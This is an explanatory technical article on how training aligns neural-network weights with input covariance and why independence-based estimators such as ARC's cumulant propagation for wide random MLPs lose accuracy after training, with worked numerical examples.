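# Why estimates that treat a network's weights as independent of its data fail after training

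## How weights and input data together set the variance of activations

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The results become the inputs of the next layer. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. To find out how a network behaves on average, or how often it produces some unusual output, people nearly always use Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results.

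A smaller body of research tries to compute such averages from the weights, without running any inputs through the network. Cumulant propagation, for instance, carries summary statistics of the activations forward from layer to layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) say they are interested in it partly because of rare events. A dangerous output that almost never occurs may not appear in a sample, but a calculation might still give a usable estimate of its probability.

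Calculations of this kind are practical only with simplifications, and a natural one is to treat the weights as independent of the data. This is true by construction at initialisation, but training makes the weights depend on the data, so estimates that still assume independence can be too low or too high. The error arises because a layer responds more strongly to some directions in its input space than to others, and the inputs also vary more in some directions than in others. Alignment, which here is unrelated to an AI system's goals, is the degree to which the directions a layer responds to most strongly coincide with given directions in its input space, in this case those along which the inputs vary most.

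### The variance of one neuron and of a whole layer

Take a layer with d inputs, collected in a vector x. One neuron has a weight vector w and a constant b, and it computes the pre-activation z = wᵀx + b. Its activation is that number after the non-linear function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The inputs vary from case to case around a mean μ, and the input covariance Σ records how: its diagonal holds the variance of each input, and the entry in row j and column k holds the covariance of inputs j and k. Σ may describe raw data or the activations of the previous layer. The variance of the pre-activation follows in one line:

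Var(z) = E[(wᵀ(x − μ))²] = wᵀ E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ] w = wᵀΣw.

The constant b shifts the mean but doesn't affect the variance. The formula holds for any input distribution with finite variances.

An error in the variance of a ReLU's input, z, causes errors in both the mean and the variance of its activation. If z is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the ReLU formula in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) gives a mean activation of about 0.40σ and a variance of about 0.34σ². Both errors then carry into the estimates for the next layer.

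For the whole layer, stack the neurons' weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W. The pre-activation variances add up to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WΣWᵀ, and since a trace does not change when the factors inside it move round in a circle,

total variance = tr(WΣWᵀ) = tr(WᵀWΣ).

The weight Gram matrix WᵀW depends only on the weights, just as Σ depends only on the inputs. The total variance depends on both matrices, including how their eigenvectors align.

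### Pairs of directions

Each of the two matrices has its own set of perpendicular directions. For Σ they are the principal components u₁, u₂, … , and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance of the inputs along uⱼ. For W they are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … , and the singular value sᵢ measures how much the matrix stretches an input that points along vᵢ. The eigenvectors of WᵀW are these same vᵢ, with eigenvalues sᵢ². Writing both matrices in terms of their eigenvectors gives

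tr(WᵀWΣ) = the sum, over all i and j, of sᵢ² λⱼ (vᵢ·uⱼ)².

The last factor is the squared overlap of vᵢ and uⱼ, meaning the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The squared overlaps of each vᵢ with all the uⱼ sum to 1, as do those of each uⱼ with all the vᵢ. The total variance therefore depends on how the fixed total for each strong direction of the weights is divided among the principal components.

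This property also determines the largest and smallest values the total can take for given eigenvalues. *Tight eigenvalue bound on the traveling salesman problem* (2025) uses it to prove an inequality of von Neumann's. A table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings, so the total is a weighted average of the totals those pairings give and must lie within their range. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) states that, over all rotations, the total is largest when the two matrices' eigenvalues are paired in the same order, largest with largest, and smallest when they are paired in opposite order. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the total reaches either extreme only when the two matrices share their eigenvectors.

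Now suppose the weights have no preferred orientation. Each squared overlap then averages 1/d, since d of them must sum to 1 and none has a claim to more than another. Putting 1/d into the double sum gives the independence prediction:

average total variance = tr(WᵀW) · tr(Σ) / d.

The pure mathematics paper *Conditional Gaussian Limits and Character Laws for Randomized Symmetric-Group Representations* (Guo, 2026) gives a proof by symmetry. The proof averages the rotated matrix OΣOᵀ over all rotations O. Because the average already covers every rotation, rotating it again doesn't change it, and only multiples of the identity matrix have that property. Rotation preserves the trace, so the average must be tr(Σ)/d times the identity. Multiplying by WᵀW and taking the trace then gives tr(WᵀW)tr(Σ)/d. Matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the usual choice at initialisation, satisfy the premise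 exactly because rotating their input space doesn't change their distribution.

### An example in four dimensions

Let d = 4, let the input covariance Σ have eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and let WᵀW have eigenvalues 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The traces are 10 and 6, so assuming independence gives an estimate of 10 × 6 / 4 = 15 for the total activation variance. If the eigenvectors of the two matrices line up in order, largest with largest, the total is 4×8 + 1×1 + 0.5×0.5 + 0.5×0.5 = 33.5. If they line up in reverse order, it is 4×0.5 + 1×0.5 + 0.5×1 + 0.5×8 = 7. The layers have the same singular values and the same input variances along the principal components, and differ only in the angles between W's right singular vectors and those components.

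Neuroscientists use the same sum to test whether the signals one brain region sends to another travel along the sending region's dominant patterns of activity. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) defines an input alignment index as the sum minus its minimum, divided by the difference between its maximum and minimum. The index runs from 0 for reversed order to 1 for full alignment.

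| Orientation | Total variance | Ratio to the prediction | Alignment index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 33.5 | 2.23 | 1 |
| Average over random orientations | 15 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Same order, but top two exchanged | 12.5 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Reversed order | 7 | 0.47 | 0 |

The neutral value of the index is 0.30 here rather than 0.5, and it changes with the eigenvalues, so a low index alone does not show that the weights avoid the dominant directions. In the third row, the strongest direction of the weights lines up with the second of four principal components, yet the total is already below the random average. The total depends almost entirely on how strongly the weights scale the one direction that carries 80 per cent of the input variance.

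The ratio of the true total to the independence prediction measures the error. It is an average over the input's principal components, each weighted by its share of the input variance. The quantity averaged is the layer's squared stretch along the component, divided by the layer's mean squared stretch over all directions. In the aligned case, the first component has a share of 0.8 and a relative squared stretch of 4/1.5, or 2.67, so it contributes 2.13 of the ratio's 2.23.

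### When there is nothing to align with

If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the inputs vary equally in every direction. The squared overlaps then drop out of the formula, the total is tr(WᵀW) times the common variance, and the independence prediction is exact for every W, trained or untrained. Wu and Pillow's index becomes zero divided by zero in this case. The prediction is also exact if the weights stretch all directions equally. Misalignment between weights and data can therefore cause an error only when both favor some directions over others. Testing an independence-based estimator on inputs with identity covariance cannot reveal this error in the first layer's weighted sums, although that layer's output activations will generally not have a covariance proportional to the identity.

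In real networks, the variance of a layer's inputs is often concentrated in a few directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer block reads and adds to, in ten language models. In the middle layers, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along the first principal component. Training produced most of this concentration, at least in the small model Pythia-160M, where the share peaked at 93 per cent after training but stayed around 4 to 5 per cent in three untrained copies. With a share of 93 per cent, a weight matrix whose squared stretch along that component was twice its average over all directions would produce about 1.9 times the predicted variance.

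Two further measurements in the same work make the figure less dramatic. The dominant component comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few positions in the text. In some models they occur almost entirely on the first token. Excluding that position reduced the share from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 92 to 88 per cent in Pythia-160M. Models of this kind also normalise the stream before multiplying it by a weight matrix. In Pythia-160M the final normalisation alone cut the share from 64 to 6 per cent, so the raw stream is a poor guide to the Σ of the inputs that the weights multiply. Even 6 per cent is far from isotropic, since an equal share across the stream's 768 dimensions would be 0.13 per cent. If the weights' squared stretch along such a component were ten times the average, the total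 variance would be about 1.5 times the prediction.

### Averages over inputs and averages over weights

The formula tr(WᵀWΣ) averages over inputs with the weights fixed, so it describes one particular network. The prediction tr(WᵀW)·tr(Σ)/d also averages over the orientation of the weights, so it describes a population of networks, and the network being studied may not be typical of them. Wu and colleagues borrow terms from physics, calling an average over inputs with fixed weights "quenched" and an average over random weights "annealed". They note that most theory of wide random networks fixes the inputs and studies the distribution over weights, whereas their algorithms use the weights of a specific network.

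An annealed figure can nevertheless serve as an estimate of a quenched one, provided that individual networks stay close to the population average. Guo also gives the exact variance over random rotations, and for the example with d = 4 it comes to 38.25, a standard deviation of 6.2 around the mean of 15. A single random layer that small is not very predictable. Width helps a great deal. Take the most lopsided inputs possible, with all their variance on one principal component, and a square weight matrix with independent Gaussian entries. By the same formula the layer's total then has a standard deviation of √(2/d) times its mean, which is 4.5 per cent for d = 1,000. (A single neuron gets no such benefit. For those inputs its variance has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times its mean, however large d is.)

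In a wide random layer, the independence assumption predicts the total variance well because nearly every orientation of the weights gives nearly the same total. Training makes the orientation depend on the data, and gradient descent can reach a rare orientation that random drawing would almost never produce. For such a layer, the average over random weights doesn't bound the prediction's error, and the only limits are von Neumann's two extremes.

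### Three estimators that keep different parts of Σ

Methods that predict activation variances differ in how much of the input covariance they keep, and "assumes independence" can describe more than one of them.

The simplest approximation keeps only the trace of Σ. Wu and colleagues do this in mean propagation, the most basic version of their algorithm, which carries forward the mean of every activation but only the average of the variances. In effect, this replaces Σ with a multiple of the identity. A neuron's estimated variance is then the average input variance times the sum of its squared weights, and summing over neurons gives exactly tr(WᵀW)·tr(Σ)/d. In the four-dimensional example, this estimate is 15 for every orientation.

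A diagonal estimate keeps a separate variance for each input and drops the covariances between inputs. In *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, Gast and Roth (2018) used one to carry uncertainty about noisy inputs through image-processing networks. They approximate the activations at every layer as independent Gaussians, so a neuron's variance is the sum of its input variances, each multiplied by the corresponding squared weight. Wu and colleagues say that tracking the whole diagonal would also lower the error of their mean propagation.

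Two inputs are enough to show the effect of ignoring covariance. Suppose each has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. A neuron with weights (1, 1) has variance 1 + 1 + 2×0.9 = 3.8, and a neuron with weights (1, −1) has variance 1 + 1 − 2×0.9 = 0.2. The diagonal estimate is 2 for both, which is almost half the true value too low for the first neuron and ten times the true value for the second. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the average ReLU activations are 0.78 and 0.18, against an estimate of 0.56. The two weight vectors point along the principal components of the inputs, which have variances 1.9 and 0.1, so the difference again comes from how the weights align with the data.

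The trace-only estimate omits the sum of wⱼwₖΣⱼₖ over all pairs of different inputs. For independent random weights with mean zero, each product wⱼwₖ averages to zero, so the sum does too. After training, the signs of these products may well match or oppose the signs of the correlations, so the terms may not cancel. The estimate also requires that large weights not be concentrated on inputs with large variance.

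How much the diagonal estimate improves on the trace-only one depends on the coordinates. If the principal components in the four-dimensional example are the individual inputs, Σ has no off-diagonal entries, and the diagonal estimate correctly gives 33.5 for the aligned layer and 7 for the reversed one. Rotating the inputs and weights together so that each principal component spreads evenly over the four inputs gives every input a variance of 2.5. The true totals don't change, but the diagonal estimate becomes 15 for both layers.

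Covariance propagation keeps all of Σ. Wright and colleagues compute the covariance matrix of the pre-activations as WΣWᵀ, which is the identity this derivation began with, now including the off-diagonal entries. For a linear layer with a known Σ, it is exact for any weights. It gives 3.8 and 0.2 for the two neurons, and a value from 7 to 33.5 for the four-dimensional layer. However, it requires more computation. For layers of width n, the computation per layer grows as n³ in Wu and colleagues' version, compared with n² for mean propagation.

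Saying that independence fails after training doesn't fully explain an estimate's error unless we also say what the estimate leaves out. A trace-only estimate can fail because the weights favour high-variance directions, and a diagonal estimate can fail because the weights match or oppose the correlations between inputs. Covariance propagation accounts for both effects, and its formula for a linear step is exact. Its errors enter at the non-linear function, where Wright and colleagues treat the pre-activations as Gaussian to compute the output statistics. Real pre-activations need not be Gaussian, and from the second layer onwards the Σ used in the exact formula is itself an estimate.

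## Cumulant propagation in randomly initialised networks

Covariance propagation approximates each layer's weighted sums as Gaussian. This is exact in the first layer if the inputs are Gaussian, but only approximate in the next layer, after a ReLU. Cumulant propagation corrects for the difference by tracking higher cumulants as well as means and covariances.

Cumulant propagation comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research non-profit. They asked whether there is a general method for estimating quantities by deduction when exact calculation is infeasible, and introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits, which are formulas built from additions and multiplications.

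The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later adopted a more specific goal, to do at least as well as random sampling. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) illustrates the hope with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, their probabilities can be multiplied to give 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. This shortcut depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they tended to occur together, multiplying their probabilities could give an answer that is wrong by a factor of up to a trillion.

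### The problem and the sampling baseline

Wu and colleagues at ARC study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Each layer has a width of n neurons. The network has L hidden layers, each consisting of a weight matrix followed by a non-linear function, and a final weight matrix that produces the outputs. The neurons have no bias terms. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps ReLU activations at a similar scale from layer to layer. The inputs are also Gaussian, with mean zero and identity covariance.

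The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs for one particular set of weights. The score is the mean squared error, averaged over many random draws of the weights. Sampling is the baseline. With N random inputs, its mean squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. Running the network on one input takes about n² operations per layer, so at a fixed depth sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε².

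### Carrying cumulants through a layer

Cumulants break the average of a product into pieces. For two variables,

E[XᵢXⱼ] = κ[Xᵢ] κ[Xⱼ] + κ[Xᵢ, Xⱼ],

where κ[Xᵢ] is the mean of Xᵢ and κ[Xᵢ, Xⱼ] is the covariance. The same pattern defines the higher orders. The average of a product of r variables is a sum over all the ways of splitting them into groups, and each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For a layer of n neurons, the cumulants of order r form a table with nʳ entries. The user picks the highest order to carry, K. The starting point is exact, since a Gaussian input with identity covariance has the identity as its second cumulant and zero for all the others.

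The matrix step is also exact, for any weights, provided the cumulants that go into it are right. Cumulants are multilinear, which means that a cumulant of weighted sums is the corresponding weighted sum of cumulants:

κ[Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ] = the sum, over all a, b and c, of Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ Wₖ꜀ κ[Xₐ, Xᵦ, X꜀],

and likewise at other orders. At order two this is the familiar WΣWᵀ. Multiplying in one copy of W at a time takes on the order of nʳ⁺¹ operations.

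The activation step is harder because a non-linear function mixes the orders. Wu and colleagues expand the function in Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. Under a standard Gaussian these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, so the expansion separates the linear part of the function's response from the quadratic part, and so on upwards. The coefficient φ̂ₖ is the average of the function's k-th derivative over a Gaussian with the neuron's own estimated mean and variance. If the pre-activations of neurons i and j are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, the covariance of their activations is

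φ̂₁(i) φ̂₁(j) c + φ̂₂(i) φ̂₂(j) c²/2 + φ̂₃(i) φ̂₃(j) c³/6 + …

This is also the series that Wright and colleagues derived for covariance propagation. For ReLUs whose pre-activations have mean zero and variance 1, φ̂₁ is 0.5, because the slope is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half. The next two coefficients are 0.40 and 0, and the series becomes 0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

If the pre-activations are not Gaussian, their third and higher cumulants add further terms. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the general case, in which each term corresponds to a diagram that links the neurons through their cumulants. A ReLU creates higher cumulants even when the pre-activations have none. For three different neurons whose pre-activations are Gaussian with mean zero, variance 1 and covariances c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃, the largest part of the third cumulant of their activations is about 0.10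 × (c₁₂c₂₃ + c₁₂c₁₃ + c₁₃c₂₃). The next weight matrix then mixes these third cumulants into the next layer's pre-activations.

The algorithm has to truncate these infinite series, which works only if the covariances are small. Two different neurons in a wide random layer typically have a covariance of order 1/√n. At width 256, a typical correlation c is about 1/16. The first term of the ReLU series is then 0.0156, and the remaining terms add only 2 per cent. But when i and j are the same neuron, c is 1. The first term then gives 0.25, while the true variance is 0.34. This 27 per cent shortfall doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

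To avoid this, the algorithm expands powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. The variance of an activation is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, and for a ReLU with a Gaussian pre-activation both have exact formulas. Similarly, a third cumulant in which neuron i appears twice and neuron j once comes from the covariance between the square of i's activation and j's activation. Wu and colleagues call these quantities power cumulants. Each neuron appears only once in a power cumulant, so all of the series are expansions in small covariances.

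### Deciding what to keep

The typical size of each cumulant determines how much the algorithm can safely leave out. For random networks of width n with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that an order-r cumulant of the pre-activations has a mean square of order at most n¹⁻ʳ. The bound rises to n²⁻ʳ if every neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times. Variances therefore keep a constant size as the network gets wider, while covariances between different neurons have a mean square of order 1/n, and third cumulants 1/n².

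To reach a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ, the algorithm can ignore any term whose mean square is that small. When K is even, it can ignore every cumulant above order K. When K is odd, a few entries of order K + 1 are too large to ignore. At K = 1 these are the variances, and at K = 3 they are the fourth cumulants in which neurons appear in pairs, such as κ[Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ]. The algorithm keeps only the sum of these entries over all i and j, which Wu and colleagues call the full trace, and treats it as if it were spread evenly over all directions in the layer.

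| K | Statistics carried | Mean squared error | Operations, basic version | Operations, factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means; trace of the covariance | 1/n | n²L | same |
| 2 | Means; covariances | 1/n² | n³L | same |
| 3 | Orders 1 to 3; full trace of order 4 | 1/n³ | n⁴L | n³L² |
| 4 | Orders 1 to 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵L | n⁴L² |

*Orders of magnitude, without constant factors; the errors are for fixed depth.*

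The factorised version gives the same estimates with less computation. At K = 3 and width 256, the table of third cumulants has 16.8 million entries, but most come from products of covariances like those above, so the algorithm can store the table as a sum of products of three vectors. The matrix step then multiplies each vector by W, which removes one factor of n from the operation count. Every layer adds another 6n products, so the operation count grows with the square of the depth. Going by the leading terms, the factorised version of K = 3 needs about a fifth as many operations at width 256 with 4 hidden layers, and the advantage shrinks as the network gets deeper.

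### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove in their main theorem that the factorised algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of the width, n. To reach this error, the algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε².

The error is an average over random weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular network. It holds in the limit of large width with the depth fixed. The factor of n holds only when ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller. For looser tolerances, the theorem guarantees only that the basic version matches sampling. ε also may not shrink faster than every power of 1/n, because K would then have to grow without limit.

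The proof also covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to ReLU and similar functions but identify two obstacles. Some of ReLU's Hermite coefficients grow without bound as a neuron's variance approaches zero. They also don't expect the infinite series to converge at any fixed width, but they do expect a series cut off after a fixed number of terms to become more accurate as the width grows.

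Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Their measurements roughly agree, with errors growing like Lᴷ in deeper networks. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth, so at any given width, sampling should do better once the network is deep enough.

### Experiments at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each configuration, Wu and colleagues averaged over five random draws of the weights and used the estimate from about 17 billion sampled inputs as the ground truth. They compared methods by floating-point operations because their code was not efficient enough for a fair comparison of running times. In running time, the algorithms still beat sampling at 2 hidden layers, but they generally did worse than the operation counts suggest.

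At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorised algorithms had roughly a thousandth of the error of sampling for the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 10 to 100. With 8, they became less accurate than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. The algorithms performed poorly on narrow networks, and in some of them a higher K made the estimate worse. Results with GELU and tanh activations were similar to those with ReLU.

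To test estimates of rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with sampling that used about the same compute, enough for 5,695 samples. Sampling gives poor estimates of probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, where guessing zero is more accurate. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times lower than 1 in 5,695, or about 2 in a million, and it remained more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower.

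One of the alternatives fitted a Gaussian to the sampled pre-activations and computed the probability in its tail. Replacing the sampled mean and variance with those from cumulant propagation made little difference, so most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Another alternative also used a sampled third cumulant. It did better than the Gaussian fit but worse than cumulant propagation, which estimated the third cumulant more accurately than sampling did.

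When Wu and colleagues removed the power cumulants and the extra trace from the method, its mean squared error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and it could not compete with sampling. At K = 1 this ablated version sets every variance to 1, and at K = 2 it uses only the first term of the series for the variance of an activation, which produces the 27 per cent shortfall calculated above. The weights were random, so a variance that is wrong by a constant factor is enough to cancel the benefit of width, even without any alignment between the weights and the data.

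In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest for better estimators on random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC set the first round at width 256 with 8 hidden layers and acknowledged that its own methods "break down as the depth grows". Phase 1 raised the depth to 32, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, which closed in October, the organisers changed to width 1,024 and depth 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive. This cut L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as 4 layers at width 256. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, describes a Phase 1 entry that used no sampling and had about four times the error of quasi-Monte Carlo for the same number of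 operations. Carrying the full table of third cumulants would have used 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget.

### Where the method relies on random weights

The accuracy of the first layer's estimates doesn't depend on the weights being random. Because the input covariance is the identity, even K = 1 gives the correct variances of the first pre-activations for any weights. These pre-activations are also exactly Gaussian, so the estimated means of the first ReLU activations are exact too. In a network with one hidden layer, the outputs are weighted sums of those activations, which is why Wu and colleagues find that their procedures are exact for such networks. Alignment can cause errors only from the second layer onwards.

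The rest of the proof relies on each weight matrix being drawn at random, independently of the earlier ones. To bound the error at one layer, Wu and colleagues hold the earlier weights fixed and average over the next matrix. The errors and discarded cumulants from earlier layers are independent of that matrix, so most of their contributions cancel. Training breaks this independence, even if each matrix still looks random by itself, because gradient descent adjusts each layer in response to the activations it receives from earlier layers.

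The Alignment Research Center's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* states that the methods rely on random initialisation, and that particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can matter much more after training. Neither that post nor the paper works out how aligned weights would affect each approximation. The examples below are inferences from the paper's formulas, and they use deliberately simple or extreme weights.

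At K = 1, cumulant propagation reduces the covariance to its trace. This is mean propagation, the estimate described in the previous section. For a neuron with random weights w, the terms it leaves out of wᵀΣw are as likely to be positive as negative. Wu and colleagues calculate that, in a random layer, the mean squared difference between the neurons' variances and their average is of order 1/n, which is no larger than the error allowed at K = 1.

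The covariance that mean propagation discards is far from isotropic, even in a random network. By the ReLU series, the covariance of the first layer's activations is roughly ¼WWᵀ plus 0.18 times the identity. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ lie between 0 and 8, by a standard result on large random matrices, so the variances along the principal components run from about 0.18 to 2.18, with an average of 0.68. A second-layer neuron with random weights draws on all these components about equally, so the average is a good estimate of its variance. If its weights pointed along the top component, its variance would be 3.2 times the estimate, and if they pointed along the bottom component, it would be about a quarter of the estimate. Neither ratio gets closer to 1 as the network gets wider, so extra width should not reduce the error, as in the ablation.

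At K = 2, covariance propagation carries all of Σ and would get both of those neurons right. Its weak point is the activation step, where Wu and colleagues keep only the first term of the series for two different neurons. That is accurate when correlations are small, around 1/16. But in the first layer the covariance of two pre-activations is the dot product of their weight vectors, and training can give many neurons similar or opposite weights, so their correlations can be much larger.

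If two first-layer neurons have weights w and −w, and their pre-activations z and −z have variance 1, the sum of their ReLU activations is the absolute value of z, which has a variance of 0.36. The algorithm correctly estimates the variance of each activation as 0.34, but it estimates their covariance as −0.25 instead of −0.16. It therefore estimates a variance of 0.18 for a second-layer neuron that adds the two activations, which is half the true value. A neuron that subtracts one activation from the other recovers z, and the algorithm estimates its variance as 1.18 instead of 1.

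Repeating these neurons makes the first error much larger. With 128 copies of each, a neuron that adds up all 256 activations has 256 times the variance that the algorithm estimates. The absolute value of z has no linear part, so the first term of the series does not capture it, and only the exact treatment of the individual variances keeps the estimate above zero. The algorithm at K = 3 also keeps the term in c², which removes most of this error. Kuang and Lin (2026) calculate these covariances exactly. Wu and colleagues cite that work and say that using exact covariances would make very little difference in their setting, but that judgement depends on the covariances being small.

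**At every K, the algorithm assumes that pre-activations are close to Gaussian.** It sets all cumulants above a certain order to zero, apart from the extra trace. The central limit theorem justifies this, since a weighted sum of many activations is nearly Gaussian if no small group of them dominates. The activation of a ReLU with a mean-zero Gaussian pre-activation has a skewness (its third cumulant divided by the cube of its standard deviation) of 1.64. If a neuron received 256 independent activations of this kind, the skewness of their weighted sum would typically be about 0.025 with random weights, 0.10 with equal positive weights, and 1.64 with all the weight on one input. Real activations are not independent, because they all depend on the same network input. If training makes many of them vary together, a weighted sum can stay far from Gaussian even when every weight is small.

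At odd K, the algorithm keeps only the full trace of the next order's cumulants, so K = 3 treats the fourth cumulants much as K = 1 treats the covariance. The reason is again symmetry. A Gaussian weight matrix has no preferred orientation, so averaging over it leaves only the part of the fourth cumulants that is unchanged by rotation, and the full trace determines that part.

Suppose instead that the activations have a large fourth cumulant along one direction, as they would if they occasionally took a large value there, and none along any other. Spreading the full trace evenly over all directions of a 256-dimensional layer gives each direction 3/(256 × 258) of the original value. This is exactly the average over randomly oriented neurons, but it is about 22,000 times too small for a neuron whose weights point along the special direction. Wu and colleagues also describe an augmented version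 of the algorithm that keeps more of the fourth order and drops only the traceless part, which gives zero when any two of its indices are set equal and summed over. However, the traceless part makes up nearly all of a fourth cumulant concentrated in one direction.

Raising K therefore improves the treatment of the lower orders, but the algorithm still relies on the weights being random for whatever it leaves out. Estimates of rare events are the most vulnerable to error because small probabilities are very sensitive to the shape of the distribution. If an event requires a Gaussian pre-activation to rise five estimated standard deviations above its mean, its estimated probability is about 3 in 10 million. If the true variance is twice the estimate, the actual probability is about 2 in 10,000, roughly 700 times higher.

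## A single layer trained by gradient descent

Cumulant propagation relies on a network's weights being independent of its data. Gradient descent ends that independence because it changes a layer's weights by adding multiples of the layer's inputs.

### Why updates point along the inputs

Gradient descent measures the network's error with a loss function ℓ and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In a layer with pre-activations z = Wx, the weight in row i and column j affects the loss only through zᵢ, to which it contributes Wᵢⱼxⱼ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ times xⱼ. Let e be the error signal, the vector with entries −∂ℓ/∂zᵢ. One training example then changes the matrix by ηexᵀ, where η is the learning rate, and after n examples

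W = W₀ + η (e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + eₙxₙᵀ).

Training moves each neuron's weight vector by a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this fact to describe a trained layer as a memory of its training. The layer's response to a new input x is W₀x, where W₀ is the initial weight matrix, plus a sum of the error signals from training, each scaled in proportion to the dot product of x with the training input paired with that signal. In a hidden layer, each of those training inputs is the vector of activations that earlier layers produced at that step.

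Momentum doesn't change the argument. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that, for least squares, any method that starts in the span of the inputs and only forms linear combinations of gradients and earlier weights will stay there. The usual version of Adam leaves the span, according to *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020), because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. In the extreme case, where the rescaling keeps only the signs, a gradient along the input (2, 1) becomes a step along (1, 1), which is still only 18 degrees away from the input.

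Staying in the span restricts the weights only if there are fewer examples than dimensions. With more data, alignment comes from the uneven spread of the inputs. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and a neuron's error signals are +1 or −1 at random, independent of the inputs. The sum of its updates is then a random vector with covariance proportional to Σ, so it tends to be larger along the high-variance directions even though the errors carry no information about the inputs. The average variance this change produces is proportional to tr(Σ²), while the independence prediction is proportional to tr(Σ)²/d. Their ratio, d·tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ)², is never below 1, and for the earlier eigenvalues of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 it is 2.62.

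### How fast a neuron learns each component

Linear regression shows what happens when the errors are meaningful. Take one neuron with output wᵀx and mean-zero inputs, and train it to minimise half the mean squared difference between its output and a target. If b is the best possible weight vector, the gradient of the loss is Σ(w − b). With very small steps, and time t measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights follow

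dw/dt = Σ(b − w).

Along principal component i, multiplying by Σ just means multiplying by λᵢ, so the equation splits into separate ones: dwᵢ/dt = λᵢ(bᵢ − wᵢ). Starting from zero weights, the solution is

wᵢ(t) = bᵢ(1 − exp(−λᵢt)).

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives the same solution in matrix form. The weight along a component with variance 8 reaches 95 per cent of its final value at t = 0.37, while the weight along one with variance 0.5 takes until t = 6.

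Now let every bᵢ be 1, so that the target depends equally on all four components. At t = 0.25 the squared weights sum to 0.82, and the independence prediction is 0.82 × 10/4 = 2.06. The true variance is 6.04, of which the first component contributes 5.98.

| Time t | Weight, λ = 8 | Weight, λ = 1 | Weights, λ = 0.5 | True variance | Prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 6.04 | 2.06 | 2.93 |
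| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 8.55 | 4.27 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 9.71 | 8.65 | 1.12 |
| Convergence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

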